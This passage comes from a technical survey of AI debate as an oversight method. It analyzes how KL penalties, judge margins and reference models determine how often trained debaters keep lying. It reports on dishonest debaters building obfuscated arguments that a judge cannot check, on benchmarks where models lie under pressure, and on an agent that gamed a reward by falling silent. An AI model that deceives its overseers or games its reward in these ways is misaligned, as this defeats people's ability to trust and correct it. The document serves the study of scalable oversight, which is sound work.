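In this example, lies still become rarer because the temperature falls faster than the margin. But a developer who assumed the margin would stay at 0.44 would expect far fewer lies than remain.

A critic that recognizes an error must still convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues tested the two skills separately by training critics on the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do it well. One rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or the judge rarely changed its verdict. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, adding a critic improved the judge's classification score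 by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to train the critic. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) generated many responses and kept the most successful ones, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Kenton and colleagues report that, in this work, adding a critic improved accuracy but optimizing it added little. In their own preliminary runs, however, an untrained critic was no better than none. The methods differed, so these results do not settle whether training a critic raises the margin.

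### Questions that debate handles badly

On some questions the margin is zero or negative even if both debaters argue perfectly. Kovařík and Carey show this in a simple model. The world has many features, and the question asks for the value of a function of them. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The model leaves out lies about the features because the judge could check and punish them. The judge updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule but ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal. Each debater does better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief and the further its opponent's answer is from that belief.

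If the answer depends on at most N features, an honest debater can win by revealing them all. If it depends on N + 1 features, the debate can end in the largest possible error. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this kind of failure can happen.

First, the truth may take longer to argue than the lie. Suppose a claim is true only if five features all equal one. They all do, but the judge initially thinks each is equally likely to be zero or one. In three rounds, the honest debater can show three of them, while the liar reveals irrelevant features. The judge then gives the claim a probability of one in four and sides with the liar, although neither debater has said anything false about any feature.

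In other debates, any hidden feature could reverse the answer, as when the question is whether an odd number of features equal one. The judge then stays at even odds unless one debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, so arguing for the true answer gives no advantage. With a different prior, the judge switches from confidence in one answer to confidence in the other as each new feature is revealed, and the last speaker wins.

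A liar can also waste the honest debater's time by raising a problem that looks fatal but can be answered, though only over several rounds. If the debate ends before the answer is complete, the judge is left with the wrong impression.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of the speakers changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic always spoke last and learned to save its attack for that turn.

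Their model also has a favorable case, in which the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. The order of speaking then does not matter, there is only one optimal answer, and the judge's error comes from evidence the debaters did not have time to present.

### Obfuscated arguments

In that model, the debaters know everything about the world and lack only time. Real debaters may also be unable to find the flaw in a false argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe debates they ran between people, where they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

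The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know to be composite although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing in two steps that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that at least one step is wrong, but would need to know something about the factors to say which. If the debate splits each range again and again, nearly every small range that the judge checks contains no factor.

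Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a real debate, since the honest debater might convince the judge that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it. But they believed a dishonest debater could build arguments just as hard to refute for every physics question they had studied. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and supports its answer, then repeats this with more claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument therefore almost certainly contains an error, but even the dishonest debater does not know where.

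The judge then has to distinguish an argument whose steps are all correct from one whose steps are almost all correct. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the truth.

If one step in a 100-step false argument is wrong, and the debaters can do no better than check a step at random, they find the error one time in a hundred, so the margin is about 0.01. That would be enough for honesty without a KL penalty, but at a temperature of 0.1 it reduces the odds of lying by only about 10%. Reducing them a hundredfold would take a temperature of about 0.002.

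### Whether a losing debater has a reason to be honest

Another objection is that honesty may be an equilibrium without being any better than lying. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on an internet forum, assumes that every bad argument has a rebuttal that explains what is wrong with it. The essay allows that an honest argument may also have a convincing but dishonest rebuttal. Two debaters can then keep rebutting each other until the debate ends, and whoever speaks last wins.

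If the first debater tells the truth, the second loses by conceding. If it replies with a convincing lie instead, it has an even chance of winning the exchange that follows. When both debaters answer at the same time, both can tell the truth and tie, but a debater that lies also ties on average. In the comments, the essay's author accepted that an honest equilibrium exists but called it "extremely weak", because a debater would do equally well by lying.

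The margin is zero when the judge favors neither true nor false answers, as when it flips a coin. The KL penalty then favors whatever the starting model already did.

The essay proposes different rewards to make honesty strictly better. A debater gains one point for a convincing rebuttal and loses two if its opponent rebuts it, so conceding is better than telling a lie that the opponent will expose. These rewards do not add up to a constant, so the proof that there is only one equilibrium no longer applies, and the essay warns that there may be many. A commenter objected that the first debater could lie and the second concede for fear of losing two points to a dishonest reply. More generally, if every argument has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones. The author largely agreed.

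The objection no longer holds if some true arguments have no convincing rebuttal and the debate is long enough to reach them. A liar then loses instead of tying, and the margin in the two-debater game is ½. The essay's author thought that a sufficiently clever opponent could probably find a convincing rebuttal to anything, but that dishonest rebuttals might be much harder to find. If so, the margin would depend on how capable the debaters are and could shrink as they improve.

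### Prover–estimator debate

Obfuscated arguments work because the honest debater has to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) propose a game in which that debater only has to say how likely a flaw is. A prover answers a question and divides its argument into subclaims, and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and human judgment decides the last round. In each round, the prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error, with a larger gain for a larger error, and loses if it got the direction wrong.

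Suppose that an argument has ten subclaims and exactly one is false, but neither player knows which. The estimator can give the overall argument no chance of being right and each subclaim a 90% chance. If the prover bets that a subclaim is more than 90% likely to be true, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing. To profit from a false argument, the prover would have to know more about the location of the error than the estimator does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided that each round has few subclaims. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round.

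The same rule could hurt honest provers, because an estimator could cast doubt on a true argument by making every subclaim slightly less likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable (this ρ is unrelated to the reference odds) if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ · ε of being wrong. An earlier version of their paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 version corrects.

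For example, suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the conclusion that most studies favor the drug is 4-stable. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is only 100-stable, because a single error placed at random always overturns the conclusion, even though each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

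The protocol needs stability to protect true arguments, but it can defeat false ones without it. If a prover has only unstable arguments for a true answer, it loses, just as it would with a false answer. The margin then disappears, so the protocol is safe but useless for that question.

When the argument is ρ-stable, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. A prover that always lies gets almost nothing. In the older kind of debate, with ten subclaims in each of three rounds, checking at random would give a difference of 0.001 between the two payoffs. In a prover–estimator debate of depth three, the guaranteed difference is about 0.06 if the argument is 2-stable and 0.004 if it is 4-stable.

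The theorem does not include a KL penalty. With one, payoff differences this small would have almost no effect on lying. If the payoff difference is used in place of the margin, a difference of 0.004 at a temperature of 0.1 reduces the odds of lying by only about 4%. A developer would have to use a much lower temperature or much larger rewards to reduce those odds substantially.

The paper's equilibrium result leads to the same conclusion. Under that result, the prover will almost always be right if both players come close enough to their best possible payoffs. For a 4-stable argument of depth three, guaranteeing even 75% accuracy requires them to come within about 0.0002 of those payoffs. A player with a KL penalty gives up some of its payoff to stay near the reference policy, and could easily give up more than 0.0002.

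### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play this game. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and further runs used models with three and eight billion. Larger models replaced the human judge, with a majority vote to reduce errors. They trained the estimator directly on the judge's labels for the subclaims, and trained the prover by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting model.

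Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was usually negative. The prover's KL divergence from its starting model, the reference policy, barely changed, so it still played almost exactly as it had before training. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to one half.

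Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation of the theory, but they argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, because the incentives in the theory did not turn into something the models could learn. Their evidence for a structural failure is thin. In the main runs, they trained for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only once every five, or about 20 times in total. A prover could stay near its reference policy because the margin is close to zero, because the penalty is too strong for its rewards, or because it had too little training, and we cannot distinguish these causes from these runs. They also kept the debates shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

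## How much falsehood the reference model brings

For a given margin and temperature, doubling the reference odds ρ doubles the odds of lying after training. Measured values of ρ for language models on hard factual questions range from below 0.1 to above 3.

### Why every answer has some probability

Before writing each token, a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

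P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a finite text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker, so it is positive too. The model therefore has full support and, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out, will sometimes produce falsehoods.

Computers round very small probabilities to zero. In a common 16-bit number format, the smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a token that scores more than about 17 below the top one gets a probability of exactly zero. In 32-bit format, the gap has to be about 100. A whole text of 500 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which is too small for 32-bit format even if the text is true. Programs therefore add the logarithms of token probabilities, which also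 keeps the KL penalty finite. Some samplers also set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. But a model's common errors have probabilities far above these limits, so rounding does not remove them.

### From texts to answers

The reference probability of a false answer adds up all its wordings:

μ(false) = Σ μ(y), over every text y that asserts something false.

This sum can be large even if the model is more likely to give the truth than any particular falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct date 5% of the time and each wrong date 0.2% of the time, and otherwise answers "I don't know". The correct date is 25 times as likely as any one wrong date, but the wrong dates together have a probability of 73%, so ρ is about 15.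 With a margin of 0.3 over every wrong date and a temperature of 0.1, a trained debater that names a date is still wrong 42% of the time.

An admission of ignorance is neither true nor false here, so it does not count toward ρ. But debaters usually have to answer. If a model abstains mainly on questions it would get wrong, forcing it to answer raises ρ.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, a stage known as pretraining. Kalai and colleagues ask how often the resulting model must produce errors even if its training text contains none. They relate this to a classification task in which half the examples are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model can act as a classifier by labeling a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of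 possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid texts, their main bound is

**error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.**

Here δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it labels valid and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the model labels an error valid, it gives that error a probability of more than 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

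The other mistake is to label a valid text as an error. Suppose such texts make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the test. A well-calibrated model also puts about 10% of its own output below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because at most |V| valid texts fall below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

The bound assumes a finite set of plausible texts and error-free training data. Errors in the data would normally raise the model's error rate. The bound is informative only when δ is small and errors greatly outnumber valid texts. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities alone.

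For facts that follow no pattern, a theorem implies that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a correction that depends on the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate on these birthdays is only 8% with a million training examples and 18% with a hundred million.

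The main bound gives no useful limit for a question with one true and one false answer, because |V|/|E| is then one. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice. With two options, the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same family could achieve. A model's design may prevent it from doing better. For example, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it reads chunks of words rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one D.

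None of this sets a minimum amount of falsehood for the reference model in debate training, which has usually had further training after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are not inevitable, because a system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise admits ignorance would make none. But most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, which rewards developers for models that guess. A debate creates the same incentive to guess if admitting ignorance always loses.

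### Measured rates of false answers

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the successor to that paper, tests four leading models from 2025 on the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. It reports each model's accuracy and a second score that subtracts wrong answers, which together give the share of wrong answers. The last column below comes from another test, in which the models were instructed to make their best guess. In that column, every response that was not correct counts as false.

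| Model | True | False | ρ | ρ when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.81 | 1.17 |

Claude Opus 4.5 abstained most and had the largest increase in ρ when told to guess. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, so its ρ was above 3.

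Newer models do better. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, even the best models gave correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones, so their ρ was just below 1. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. On this harder set, Claude Fable 5.1 was right 68% of the time and wrong about 22%, for a ρ of 0.32. Judging from its scores, Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 59% of the time and wrong about 5%, for a ρ of 0.08.

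Gemini 4 Carbon's figure is low because it abstains, so it might be the worse reference model for debate. If both models had to answer every question and all their extra guesses were wrong, ρ would be about 0.7 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 0.47 for Claude Fable 5.1.

These benchmarks use questions chosen for their difficulty, so they overstate how often the models are wrong in ordinary use. To find ρ for a particular debate, a developer would have to give the reference model the debate's instructions and sample its answers to similar questions with known answers. For questions that nobody can check, the developer can only extrapolate from those results.

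The reference model's average rate of false answers is also not enough to determine the residue. If the model gives a false answer 20% of the time on every question, and the margin is three times the temperature, the residue is 1.2%. If it instead gives a false answer 1% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 96% of the time on the rest, its average rate is still 20%, but the average residue is 11%, nearly all of it from questions the reference model usually gets wrong. Estimates of the residue based only on a benchmark average therefore tend to be too low.

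### Errors and statements the model does not believe

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguished lies from mistakes, which a benchmark of factual knowledge cannot do. They asked a model about the same fact in two ways. They used a neutral prompt, repeated three times, to establish what they call the model's belief, which is the answer it gives consistently when nothing encourages it to lie. Another prompt gave it a reason to state something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the belief, whether or not the belief was correct.

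Among the ten models listed by name, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more often (rank correlations were 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty). Another language model assigned the labels, and the resulting verdicts matched the researchers' own in 86% of the cases they checked.

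More recent models still do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows are false if it judges them fairly harmless. On factual questions, it abstains less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic also found a "surprising number" of cases between error and lie, in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

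The formula for the residue treats all these false answers alike, but the instructions affect them differently. A prompt can make a model deny something it knows, but it cannot make the model know a birthday. Debate instructions, which tell the model to win, might work like Ren and colleagues' pressure prompts. If debate instructions raised the share of false answers from 5% to 40%, ρ would rise about thirteenfold, and so would the odds of lying after training. A low error rate in ordinary conversation therefore does not guarantee a low ρ in debate.

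### Good and bad references compared

The table shows the residue for three reference models at the same ratio of margin to temperature.

| m/τ | Reference false 1% of the time | 20% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.37% | 8.4% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 1.2% | 31% |
| 6 | 0.0025% | 0.06% | 2.2% |

The reference model could realistically put 90% of its probability on false answers for questions it usually gets wrong, or if training starts from debaters told to give wrong answers.

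The margin must be 3.2 times the temperature for the second model, and 6.8 times for the third, to reduce residual lying to 1%. In the symmetric game with two debaters, the third model's debater would still lie 5.7% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, even with a perfect judge, whose margin is 0.5.

### When lying becomes more likely than telling the truth

The reward exponentially tilts the reference policy, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) puts it, and a true and a false answer are equally likely when the tilt exactly offsets the reference odds. Setting the odds of lying to one gives

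ρ · exp(−m/τ) = 1, so **m = τ · log ρ.**

Below this threshold, the debater lies more often than it tells the truth. If the reference model is usually wrong, ρ is greater than one and the threshold is positive, so the debater is mostly truthful only if the judge favors the truth by more than that amount. If the reference model is usually right, the threshold is negative, and the debater can remain mostly truthful even if the judge tends to favor lies. In the two-debater game, the threshold corresponds to the following judge accuracies in contested debates.

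| Reference false | Accuracy at the threshold, τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 4% | 41% |
| 20% | 36% | 47% |
| 90% | 72% | 54% |

Lowering the temperature moves every threshold toward 50%, the threshold when there is no penalty. This helps a debater with a bad reference model and a good judge, but it makes a debater with a good reference model more dependent on the judge.

### An equilibrium anchored to a model's first answers

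*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) computes equilibria of a game in which KL penalties keep the players close to reference policies taken from a language model. The game is cooperative, unlike debate. A generator receives an instruction to answer correctly or incorrectly and picks an answer from a list. A discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players get one point if the guess is right.

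The players' points do not depend on whether an answer is true. If the question were where Barack Obama was born, the players could use "Nairobi" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one, and they would win every time. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalize both players for moving away from their initial policies, which are derived from the language model's own probabilities. The players update their policies repeatedly, and after many rounds the update rule takes the same exponential form as a debater's best reply.

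With their coefficient of 0.1, a small initial preference decides the outcome. Suppose there are two possible answers and both players initially assign a probability of 60% to the right pairing of answers and labels. The update rule then leads to an equilibrium in which the generator gives the true answer 99.5% of the time when asked for a correct one. If the initial probability is 40%, the generator instead gives the false answer 99.5% of the time. In a debate with a judge who favors the truth, the margin could overcome an initial preference for the wrong pairing.

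Jacob and colleagues used the equilibrium to rank answers from two small LLaMA models, without training them further. On a set of difficult school science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 47% to 58%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it improved by only about one point, although the 13-billion-parameter model gained more.

The choice of reference strongly affected accuracy on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The larger model chose the better answer 60% of the time as a generator and 69% as a discriminator. With equal penalties, the equilibrium reached only 61%. Accuracy rose to 71% when Jacob and colleagues made the generator's penalty ten times weaker and the discriminator's ten times stronger, which tied the result more closely to the discriminator, the better of the two starting policies.

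### Whether closeness to an imitator protects honesty

To keep a debater truthful despite a bad judge, a developer might use a strong KL penalty to hold it close to a reference model that imitates trustworthy people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this gives weak protection, because a debater can stay close to the reference model and still act unlike those people.

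Suppose an expert never gives a certain false answer, and a model trained to imitate the expert gives it 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the expert from the model is 0.01, so the imitation is very good by the usual standard of training. A debater that copies the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the expert.

In unfamiliar situations, an imitator has little basis for ruling things out. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every pattern a computer program could produce. They prove that once a simple event happens for the first time, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. One possible pattern is that people behave as usual until the event and then pursue the reward. This pattern fits the past data as well as normal behavior does, so the imitator has to give it some probability. More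 data would not change this, except that it would be harder to find simple events that have never happened.

They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and got more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation to 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, which got a neutral score. It used most of the allowed divergence in the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost none. Another language model preferred Mixtral's own conversations to the agent's 85% of the time with the smaller limit and 89% with the larger one.

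The threshold limits how far this argument applies to debate. A false answer with very low reference odds ρ becomes more likely than the true one only if its advantage with the judge exceeds τ · log(1/ρ). A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. At a temperature of 0.1, such a lie would need an advantage of 1, which is more than any lie can have in the two-debater game, so the penalty does protect against lies this rare. Cohen and colleagues' agent could also collect rewards throughout a conversation, whereas a debater's reward from a single verdict must outweigh the penalty for the whole change in behavior.

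At a temperature of 0.02, the same lie needs an advantage of only 0.2 to become as likely as the truth. If its advantage is 0.3, its odds relative to the truth rise from about 1:1,100 at the higher temperature to about 150:1. The same reduction in temperature almost eliminates an ordinary lie, where the truth has an advantage of 0.3. A developer who weakens the penalty to get rid of ordinary lies therefore gives up protection against rare ones that fool the judge.

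The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment supports only parts of the argument. They also assume that the people being imitated never engage in the behavior in question. This assumption is too optimistic for debate, because people often give false answers, and even a perfect imitation of them would too.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the people it imitates. If one of those models is accurate, anything those people would never do gets a probability of zero, and keeping the KL penalty finite then rules it out. The imitator requests help when its models disagree too much. No practical version exists yet. In debate, it could exclude only false answers that the people it imitates would never give, and it would also exclude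 any true answer they could never find.

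## What sets the temperature, with or without an explicit penalty

Only the ratio of the margin to the temperature matters, so a KL coefficient means little without the scale of the reward. If a debater gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a coefficient of 0.1 is a temperature of 0.1. If it gets -1 for a loss instead, every difference in reward doubles, and the same coefficient acts like a temperature of 0.05 on the original scale. With a margin of 0.3 on that scale, the change makes lies about twenty times rarer.

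Many recipes also rescale the reward automatically. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, as Wells and colleagues' method did. The original version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with large groups this division makes a penalty coefficient β act like β · σ. When two evenly matched debaters get rewards of 1 or 0, σ is about 0.5, so a coefficient of 0.1 acts like 0.05. If a proposer's reward is a share of the judge's votes, σ might be only 0.1, so the same coefficient would act like 0.01. σ also shrinks as a model settles on answers with similar rewards, so the penalty weakens during training.

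If the judge gave every true answer one fixed reward and every false answer another, the margin would cancel out of this calculation, so a margin of 0.003 would discourage lying as much as one of 0.3. Win-or-lose verdicts prevent this because chance keeps the spread of rewards near 0.5 however small the margin is.

### Coefficients in published recipes

Recipes from 2025 and 2026 use KL coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.1, or no KL penalty. These recipes are for tasks other than debate, but they show what developers consider normal.

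A KL coefficient of 0.001 is common. In its first stage of reinforcement learning, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses this value and replaces the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains a safety classifier, and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) also use 0.001. *Through the Valley* (2025) uses 0.0001, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

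At the other end, *ReviewGuard* (2026), on AI-assisted peer review, uses a KL coefficient of 0.1. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) uses 0.01, and in early 2025 the default in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, was 0.04. *In-Context VLA* (2026) tested a range of values on models that control robots. Accuracy changed little between 0.005 and 0.02 and fell outside that range, because a weaker penalty let the model drift from a good starting point and a stronger one kept it from learning.

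Several recent recipes set the KL coefficient to zero, including *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026). *Learning When to Think* (2026) does so because a penalty would discourage useful behaviors that the starting model rarely produces. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) follows an earlier argument that long reasoning takes a model so far from its starting point that the penalty serves no purpose. It adds that a KL penalty did not stop training from collapsing in its setting.

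The best penalty strength also depends on the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that, for models trained to judge other models' answers, too small a coefficient introduced biases and made performance collapse on parts of the benchmarks. Debate rewards come from a judge that debaters can fool, so a developer has more reason to keep a penalty in debate than in mathematics.

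### What a small coefficient leaves behind

At a temperature of 0.001, a margin of 0.3 multiplies the odds of lying by e⁻³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰, which is effectively zero. But a margin of 0.003 multiplies them by only e⁻³, the same factor as a margin of 0.3 at a temperature of 0.1. With that factor, a debater whose reference policy lies 20% of the time still lies 1.2% of the time.

A lower temperature therefore reduces the number of questions on which lying persists. With this reference policy, the probability left on false answers exceeds 1% whenever the margin is below about 3.2 times the temperature. The table expresses that limit as the judge's accuracy in contested debates.

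| Temperature | Margin below which the residue exceeds 1% | Judge accuracy at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 82% |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 53.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 50.32% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00032 | 50.03% |

Lowering the temperature can greatly reduce lying even on questions where a higher temperature has little effect, but only if the margin is positive. In the obfuscated argument with 100 steps, where the margin was about 0.01, a temperature of 0.1 reduced the odds of lying by only a tenth. A temperature of 0.001 would reduce them about 22,000-fold.

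### How the penalty enters training

These figures assume that training applies the penalty exactly, but a program cannot sum over every text a model might write, so it estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two common estimators in *A Comedy of Estimators*. For each sampled token, let r be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the trained one. K1 is −log r, and K3 is r − 1 − log r. Both give the right divergence on average, but K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

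Estimates of the KL penalty do not always push the model in the right direction. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that training treats it like any other reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Differentiating it directly leaves out how the policy affects which responses it samples. For K1, the gradient that remains averages to zero, so the penalty does not systematically pull the policy toward the reference policy, whatever its coefficient.

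Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with all four combinations and coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and position | Average direction of the update | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty on average | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Wrong for this KL divergence | Stable |

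K1 in the reward produced the most accurate models. With a coefficient of 0.05, it outperformed K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for the Qwen model, and by 16% and 4% for the Llama model. Lower coefficients generally gave better results. But when the program that generated responses lagged behind the model being trained, as often happens in large runs, even a coefficient of 0.005 helped keep training stable.

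For lying, the most important combination is K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular. Both Shah and colleagues and Vojnovic and Yun found that it acts like a penalty on KL(μ‖π), the ordinary KL divergence with the reference and trained policies swapped. This divergence is infinite if the trained policy gives no probability to an answer that the reference policy sometimes gives. The penalty for complete honesty is then infinite, whereas the ordinary KL penalty for it is finite.

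Vojnovic and Yun worked out where GRPO settles. For one true and one false answer, and without dividing by the spread of rewards, their condition becomes

q · [1 + (1 − q) · m/τ] = μ(false),

where q is the residue. When the margin is much larger than the temperature, q is roughly μ(false) · τ/m. The residue then falls in proportion to the temperature instead of exponentially. The next table uses a margin of 0.3 and a reference policy that lies 20% of the time.

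| Temperature | Residue with the exact KL penalty | Residue with K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.01 | about 2 in 100 trillion | 0.65% |
| 0.001 | effectively zero | 0.07% |

The difference arises because a lie with probability q contributes to the average update in proportion to q, so the pressure from the reward fades as the lie becomes rare. The exact KL penalty fades at nearly the same rate, so the lie's probability keeps falling until its log-odds have moved by m/τ. With K3 in the loss, the average push back toward the lie stays close to τ · μ(false), because rare samples of it get very large weights. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the same effect on individual tokens, calling the weights "disproportionately large, unbounded". It corrects the estimator and also drops the division by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun show that these two changes together restore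 the exponential formula.

The comparison is exact only when one token decides the answer, because K3 penalizes each token separately. Shah and colleagues did not measure how much probability remained on wrong answers, but their other measurements are consistent with the comparison. Models trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference policy in KL(μ‖π), and those trained with K1 in the reward had less varied output.

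### Training without a penalty

Removing the penalty removes the equilibrium that keeps some lies, but a finite training run still leaves some. Suppose that at each step the debater multiplies the probability of every answer y by exp(η · w(y)) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here η is the step size and w(y) is the chance of winning. In the two-answer game between two debaters, the margin does not depend on the opponent, so each step multiplies the odds of lying by exp(−η · m). After T steps from the reference policy they are

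ρ · exp(−η · T · m).

This is the formula for a KL penalty with a temperature of 1/(ηT), so that is the run's effective temperature. With a step size of 0.1, the effective temperature is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 1,000. If the margin changes during training, the formula uses its average over the steps. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise finds that under idealized learning, the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly.

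A run with a weak penalty may also stop long before it reaches equilibrium. If each multiplicative step includes the KL penalty, the effective temperature after T steps is

τ / [1 − (1 − ητ)ᵀ].

With a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a step size of 0.1, the temperature is still about 0.0105 after 1,000 steps and 0.0016 after 10,000. In the shorter run, removing the penalty would hardly change the probability left on false answers, because the length of training determines it.

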